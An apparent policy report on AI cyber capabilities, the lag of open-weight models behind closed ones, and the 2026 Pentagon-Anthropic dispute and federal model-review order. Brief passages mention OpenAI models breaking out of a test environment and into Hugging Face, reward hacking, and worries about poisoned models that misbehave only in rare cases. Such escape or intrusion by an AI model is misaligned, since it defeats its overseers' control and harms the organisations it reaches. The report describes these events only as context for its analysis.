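| CrowdStrike | Customers' computers that run Falcon | Send a bad update |
| Microsoft | Customers' accounts, and computers that take its updates | Suspend the account or send a bad update |
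| Developer of a Mythos-class model | Almost any computer that runs common software | None, short of breaking in |

A refinery can switch from Microsoft to another supplier, with some trouble, but it would still be exposed to a developer that finds flaws in all the common products. Small companies already have some of this power, because they find zero-days and sell them to governments, but they work with far fewer flaws than Anthropic does.

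AI developers' power is limited because they have no switch for turning off the software in which they find flaws. In November 2026 a start-up called Calif said it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, a programming language that many big companies depend on. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Oracle, which owns Java, then had to release an update, and the US government had to urge organisations to install it. Calif could not release the update or install it for them. A developer that wanted to disable Java systems would have to break into them, which is a crime, and some would have patched the flaw or have other defences. By contrast, an ordinary update from CrowdStrike was enough to disable computers running its software.

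A developer can still lawfully affect other people's systems by choosing when to report flaws. Reporting many at once may push organisations into the sort of rushed patching that Clayton blamed for the NSA's outage, while holding reports back leaves their systems exposed. A developer can also withdraw its own models. When Anthropic withdrew two in June 2026, everyone who relied on them lost access.

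These limits could weaken as companies use AI models to write patches as well as find flaws. Some security companies are building Anthropic's model into their products. If one of them sent out the model's patches with little human checking, a mistake by the model could spread as fast as CrowdStrike's did, and Anthropic would come much closer to being able to switch off the systems that receive the patches.

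## Rival and open-weight models: how long a lead lasts

Ukrainian soldiers who lost Starlink had no comparable service to turn to. An AI developer has that kind of power over people only while its rivals are well behind. In April 2026, some people expected the leading companies to stay ahead permanently.

### The argument for permanent exclusion

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with a few dollars could use more or less the best language model in existence. Anthropic ended this when it withheld Mythos Preview. On the pessimistic view, the public will not regain that access, because the other leading companies have similar policies on dangerous models. They would keep the strongest models for themselves and chosen partners, and sell the public older or weaker ones. The public would eventually get a model as good as Mythos Preview, but by then the companies would have a better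 one, and their power over everyone else would have grown.

There were reasons for doubt even in April. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full later that year. A company that is slightly ahead has a commercial motive to describe its product as too dangerous to sell. Developers have also always used new models internally before releasing them, so the models available to the public have always been slightly behind.

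Later releases suggest the pessimists were about half right. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as two of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved organisations and Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, to the public. A second such pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, followed in November.

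The public can again use some of the strongest models for most purposes, but not for writing exploits, which is the use that matters for cyber leverage. Access for that purpose now depends more on permission than on price or technology, and since October small companies have been able to apply for permission to do defensive work. The pessimists may still be right about unreleased models, because outsiders cannot test them.

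### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Anthropic did not stay clearly ahead of OpenAI for long. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Mythos 5, which dates from June, failed on what was probably the same network. AISI reportedly never received its successor, Mythos 5.1, so the result does not show which company is ahead now. But by December OpenAI's ordinary models, at least with their safeguards off, seem to have overtaken Mythos 5, a model the EU's cybersecurity agency had waited three months for.

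OpenAI also has a specialised model for finding and patching flaws, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it trained the model to be more cautious about what users intend and tried to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI had reason to be careful because its models had broken out of a test environment in July.

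Google's position is less clear. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag by comparing them with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This suggests that Google has not led on these tests, but gives little indication of how far behind it might be.

Customers therefore have at least two good suppliers. But all three companies are American, so a foreign government that worries about the US government gains little by switching between them. The main alternatives are Chinese open-weight models.

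### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the best closed models.

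The first test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages. The model receives a flaw and tries to exploit it in increasingly serious ways. It starts by reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, then tries to read and change memory at will, and then to control what the program does next. The most serious result is running any code it likes, which lets an attacker take over the target.

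The second test was the 32-step simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. The table also includes GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which CAISI thought was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The average ExploitBench score for the American models comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

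| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to the top of the ladder, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. Its one success raises its average, and the other nine attempts must have ended around step 15. An attacker may need only one success, but on a real network the nine failures could set off alarms. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

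The testers had switched off safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full capabilities. With safeguards on, those models would probably refuse a member of the public who asked for a browser exploit. Kimi K3's ordinary safeguards were on during testing and did not stop it from attempting any of this. For somebody without special access, the practical difference between the models was therefore smaller than the table suggests.

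The assessment also does not measure how well the model finds new flaws, an important skill, because ExploitBench gives it a flaw to work on. The network was undefended and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. K3's overall cyber rating was less certain than the other models' ratings because it rested on ExploitBench alone.

Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported. A licence may deter law-abiding companies from some uses, but it will not stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights.

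### Catching up with Mythos 5

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag by finding the closed model that each one matches and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

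Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate, putting Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six or seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general capability in 2026, so open-weight models may be a little further behind in cyber than in other work. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, could explain Kimi K3's weak exploit results. If the stronger models usually refuse to write exploits, a model trained on their output would have few examples to learn from.

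In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro soon made such a jump. Moonshot launched the model in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences.

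One of these networks, called Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security advice. Every machine has antivirus software, and the company has disabled its weaker login methods. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took over the network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. The one-attempt difference is not meaningful, but it is striking that an open-weight model did about as well as Mythos 5. Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy.

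Mythos 5 again ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing even without that change. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that a successful run with the Chinese model cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, then at three successes in ten attempts the cost is roughly $140 per network.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that, instead of training a new model from scratch, the company gave the existing Kimi K3 much more of the training that comes after a model has learned from text, including practice on tasks from hundreds of fields. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company tried to make the model worse at hacking by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. Either the cuts were too small, or a model good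 enough at general programming learns to attack networks anyway. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, whose skills also came from general improvements, favours the second explanation.

In April, Alex Stamos guessed that open-weight models might catch up at finding bugs in about six months. His guess now looks quite good, although AISI tested attacks on networks rather than bug-finding. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in November. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" since July, because closed models have improved too. Anthropic has therefore kept a lead over open-weight models, but any particular capability has stayed exclusive for only about half a year.

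Counting from release dates makes the lead look a little shorter than it is, since a developer can use a model internally before anyone else knows about it. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models in its July comparison, which probably makes the lead look slightly longer.

### How a lead can outlast itself

A company that finds flaws first still knows about them after its rivals catch up. Suppose a developer has a 26-week lead and confirms 50 flaws a week that nobody else can find, for a total of 1,300. If it reported them all, maintainers could start fixing them before rivals caught up. If it kept them secret, and a rival found half of them over the next six months, the first developer would still be the only one to know about the other 650.

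The owner of a leading model could sell the flaws it finds, as some small companies already do with zero-days. An intruder who uses a flaw to enter a network can also set up another way in, which will still work after the flaw is patched. A lead of a few months could therefore give a hostile owner access that lasts for years. An owner that wants the flaws fixed can use the same months to make software permanently safer.

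AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare. Four months would be long enough to install existing patches, which takes the typical organisation about six weeks. But thousands of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI's network tests do not measure how many of those flaws the model could find, but anyone with enough computing power can now use it to look for them.

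### One powerful company or many attackers

A developer loses some of its leverage when other people acquire a similar model, because they can search for flaws themselves instead of relying on its service. But the people who use the software may be no safer. Suppose one user in 10,000 wants to break into hospitals. A programme with 200 vetted members would probably include no such user, but a million people with access to an open-weight model would include about a hundred. A hospital that worried about Anthropic's power would then have to worry about these attackers too, and unlike Anthropic, they have no reputation to protect and no contract that anyone could cancel.

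The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and improve the model's safeguards. AISI points out that a developer loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights. Users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse requests, and nobody can recall the copies.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is already too late to keep powerful attack tools away from malicious people. "Moot" is too strong, because restricting Mythos Preview delayed the spread of the best capability by months, and during those months Glasswing's members verified more than 100,000 flaws in their software. But the article is right that restrictions only delay the spread, and that the delay was coming to an end for the capability of early 2026.

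Size still limits who can run these models privately. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3, far more than a hobbyist could afford. Most people would rent access from a company that hosts the model, and that company could check identities and keep records. But a foreign intelligence agency or a rich criminal group could afford its own chips, and smaller models will probably become as capable later.

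Defenders gain from open weights too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped models broke into, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, considers this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

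His point about speed is convincing for hospitals, which are slow even to install patches, but less so for a company like Hugging Face, which has the staff to run such a model in an emergency.

### What dependent states can do

A country without a frontier developer can be cut off from the best closed models by another government, as the June withdrawal showed, while its attackers use open-weight ones. Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no such country could realistically train a competitive model of its own. Each model is projected to cost one to three billion dollars in late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion more and needs up to 180 megawatts of power. The country would then have to spend more each year to keep up.

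They propose a set of cheaper measures. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Measure | What a government would do | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | Negotiate advance notice and exemptions for allies | No estimate | The other government may break its promise |
| Local running of models | Own the computers that serve ministries and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips are still imported |
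| Open weights | Store copies and adapt them to local needs | Under $10 million per adapted model | Developers may not publish future weights |
| Pooled capacity | Share computing centres with other countries | No estimate | Members must agree on who goes first in a crisis |
| Talent and testing | Train people to judge and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Experts may move abroad |
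| Basic security | Install patches, protect passwords and monitor networks | No estimate | It takes sustained effort across thousands of organisations |

A power company that followed this advice would use two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model ready on computers in its own country. It would regularly practise switching to the spare model. If a foreign government then cut off access to the company's main supplier, the company could carry on working with a worse model. The United States has also told its own national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers, which suggests the advice is reasonable.

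Access guarantees are the weakest measure on the list, at least when one country negotiates alone. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and after that it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A written promise of access to AI would be worth having because it might give a government notice before access ended, but a careful government would not rely on it.

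Open weights are a better safeguard, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country already has and can run. Kimi K3.1 Pro makes them more useful than they were when Woodward and Rogoyski wrote, since the fallback is now only about five months behind on at least one important kind of test. That may be good enough for reviewing code or sorting through security alerts, but it may not be enough against an attacker with the newest closed model.

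This supply could also end. China might stop its companies from publishing their strongest models, particularly if somebody used them against Chinese targets. In July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Companies including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta published a statement supporting open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington the same week. They may be right about the danger, but they would also lose business to a free competitor. If the United States persuaded its allies to adopt such restrictions, it would have influence over both their main supply and their fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a website or a hosting company.

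Britain shows how much a fairly rich country can buy. It has committed £2 billion to public computing, and its testing body, AISI, is one of the world's best. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading company's training cluster draws at least 25 times as much. British users lost access in June along with everybody else. Britain's remaining weakness is mostly diplomatic, because having more computers would not oblige Washington to keep American models available.

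A more basic difficulty for poorer countries is that they may lack organisations that can make use of models like Mythos. In *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, Jili (2026) connects access to such models with this institutional capacity. A government could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and use it to look for flaws in the software that runs its hospitals. Somebody would then have to check the findings, persuade suppliers to fix the flaws and get hundreds of hospitals to install the patches. Even Anthropic, with hired experts, has struggled with the checking.

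Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, likewise treats sovereignty as a capacity that a country builds. Buying equipment is not enough and can make matters worse. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, draws on research in Kenya to argue that policies made in the name of digital sovereignty do not always give a country more autonomy. A country that spent heavily on a national data centre full of American chips would remain dependent if only a foreign contractor knew how to run it.

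A government with little money should probably spend it on basic security first. That helps against every attacker, whichever model they use, and most break-ins still rely on familiar weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a pound spent this way "almost certainly buys more protection today" than one spent on training a model.

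## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even the United States depends on its AI developers to some extent. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. The government barred the company from defence work, and Anthropic sued. Within two months, other parts of the government were reportedly using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

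American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

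Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, so the military's use of Claude for hacking was not in dispute. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself could pick a target and launch a strike.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

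On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat is hard to reconcile with the first, which implies that the company is too dangerous to use.

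Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

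### What the designation does

The designation is much narrower in law than Hegseth's announcement suggested. It bars Anthropic from certain Pentagon contracts, as a direct supplier or a subcontractor. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers in the California case gave assurances that an aircraft maker with Pentagon contracts could still use Claude in its civilian business. They also said that, under the designation at issue in that case, the company could use Claude under a general licence to help write software for a national-security system. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

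Customers reacted to the broader threat anyway. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

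### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit), three judges |
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
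| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2-1, 25 September |

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked both February orders and the designation under the 2010 law, then ruled against them in August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his assessment as one reason the risk had grown.

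She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand, and that the 2010 law targets covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The Pentagon had also skipped some of the law's safeguards. It had to consider less intrusive measures, but Lin found no sign that it had. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

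The Washington judges deferred more to the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's September ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They started from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent the model from doing certain things. The restrictions had stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests more than once. A disagreement had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be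 sure Claude would do what it needed.

To treat this as a supply-chain risk rather than a complaint about an unsuitable product, the majority had to decide what "manipulate" means. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority adopted a neutral definition, roughly skilful arrangement or control, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On this reading the law requires no bad motive or secrecy, and what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". A developer's ability to control what its model will do can therefore be a security risk in itself, even if the developer is open about it and means well.

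The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). She dissented from the ruling, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to deal with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it can and will enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She seems right, and the definition could affect many companies,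 because software licences routinely restrict what customers may do.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference between the courts, since Anthropic fits the term "any person" more easily than "an adversary". But the courts also disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which the wording doesn't explain. The majority thought it acted because Anthropic refused the clause. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to these measures, partly because the government had told her it would worry about Anthropic altering its models whatever the contract allowed.

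On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample.

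For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans, although any agency may still lawfully stop buying from it.

### Three ways to control a model

A supplier can control how a customer uses its model through the contract, through the model's training, or by changing or withdrawing the model later. Michael's assessment combined these three methods, but the evidence for each is quite different.

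The two restrictions were contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there, so it might never have found out if an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance. Michael, however, said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. If that is accurate, executives would have had a say in the middle of an operation, though only for these two uses.

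Training gives a developer a different kind of control, because the model may refuse a task. The D.C. Circuit gave this the most weight. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has said include respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might refuse a surveillance task even if the contract allowed it.

There is little evidence that trained refusals had caused the military trouble. The one case of refusals that Lin describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Trained refusals are therefore a real form of control, but the case is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

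The most alarming claim came on 17 March, when Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not dispute, that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before installing.

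A week later, Michael filed another statement that omitted the claim about a shut-off. The government's lawyers then argued only that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" model in the future. Unlike SpaceX with Starlink, Anthropic could not shut off the models on the Pentagon's systems. Its online customers are more exposed because Anthropic can withdraw models from them, as it did with two models in June.

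The worry about future models has some basis. The Pentagon tests a model with prompts that resemble real work, and these could miss bad behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. Because the risk is shared, it is a poor reason to exclude only one supplier and a better reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly.

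Anthropic could also refuse to supply new models. The Pentagon would keep the old ones, but these would quickly fall behind because the best models improve every few months. This gives the company some leverage, but it works slowly and would not stop an operation already under way.

### Mythos and the agencies

The government did not behave as if Anthropic were a saboteur, since Hegseth's announcement required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out to the appeals court that the Pentagon was meanwhile banning other contractors from using Claude, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

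Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos Preview before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, ten days after the public announcement, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The California court cites news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court.

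Lin took all this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. There could be an innocent explanation, since a dishonest model would do less harm searching a copy of some code for flaws, where an agency can check each finding, than planning an attack. Even so, that work is sensitive, because a foreign spy would want a list of unpatched flaws in government systems. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

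### Private veto or freedom to contract

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argues that companies may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military relies on for its missions should not keep control over lawful uses. On this view, elected officials should decide what weapons the country uses and whom it watches, because voters cannot remove the executives of a company that becomes part of classified systems and then insists on its own answers to those questions.

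But Anthropic's refusal did not work as a veto, because the Pentagon could still get what it wanted elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The dispute is therefore a weak case of government-like power.

The refusal would look more like a veto if every leading developer insisted on the same restrictions, or if one model were so much better that the others could not replace it. Neither was true in February. A later model could have that large a lead, though leads in AI have so far been short.

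Amodei justifies one of his two restrictions by saying that the product is not reliable enough for a dangerous job, which is an ordinary thing for a manufacturer to tell a customer. His restriction on surveillance rests partly on a view that the law is out of date, which is a political judgement. A company is entitled to act on such a judgement by declining to sell, but it should not expect the government to treat the judgement as binding. Amodei himself has said that Congress should settle the matter.

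### Protection or punishment

The best argument for the designation is that a military at war needs to know what its equipment will do. At the hearing, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The most concrete example is the disagreement over the operation abroad, though it seems minor in Lin's account of what appears to be the same episode. In a comment to a software supplier, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, but the company took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

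The Pentagon could have dealt with its uncertainty by ending the contract, which nobody disputes it was free to do. It argued that ending it would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. The concern is reasonable, although Michael's assessment does not mention it, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably handle it.

The wider measures are much harder to justify as protection. Trump's order covered agencies with no part in national security, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Hegseth's order would have stopped an arms maker from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. Given these measures and the public insults, Lin's conclusion that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic is persuasive. The narrower exclusion that the appeals court upheld is easier to defend as policy, but the same officials imposed it in the same week, so it is hard to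 believe that their motives for it were entirely different.

According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands. Such punishment can also affect companies that never argue with the government, because a developer that knows the risk may drop a safety restriction without being asked.

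### Who had the stronger hand

Until late February the two sides were fairly evenly matched. The Pentagon had other suppliers, but its classified systems already used an Anthropic model that it admired and that would take months to remove. Losing the contract, worth up to $200 million, would have hurt Anthropic much less than losing other customers who might follow the Pentagon's lead.

The government was far stronger after 27 February. It put business worth billions of dollars in doubt with two social media posts, before anyone had completed a formal finding. Anthropic's only real option was to sue, and the first court order in its favour took almost a month.

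That order and the announcement of Mythos Preview, less than two weeks apart, improved Anthropic's position. Agencies wanted the model, which had no obvious competitor for a few weeks, and this gave the White House a reason to talk to the company. The Pentagon still did not lift the designation. In June, the Commerce Department showed with its export-control order that it could disrupt Anthropic's business far beyond defence.

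The September ruling strengthened the Pentagon again, but only by letting it exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain. The Pentagon has not made the company drop either restriction. It could have tried to do so under the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth chose the designation instead.

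## The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and federal review of new models

The Pentagon's measures limited who could do business with Anthropic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, sending a letter that led the company to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing them. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any plan to require developers to get a licence.

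### The terms of Executive Order 14409

Until then, federal testing of new models depended on agreements with individual companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes early agreements that gave the government's standards institute access to major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

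Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its full text appears in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The main process works like this:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of how capable AI models are in cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
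3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

A developer that wanted to give a new model to some banks and power companies on 31 October would give officials access at the start of the month. The public might get the model some time after the companies did. The 30 days come before the release to these trusted partners, though many press reports described them as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order puts no limit on the trusted-partner stage. In theory, a developer and the government could restrict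 a model to trusted partners permanently.

The order's licensing clause says only that "this section" does not authorise any compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. A third prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government, so a developer could not rely on the licensing clause in court.

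The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing's 100-million-person threshold tended to exclude such organisations. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service could not determine where the money would come from.

### From release to shutdown in three days

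Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5 and went to a small number of Glasswing members.

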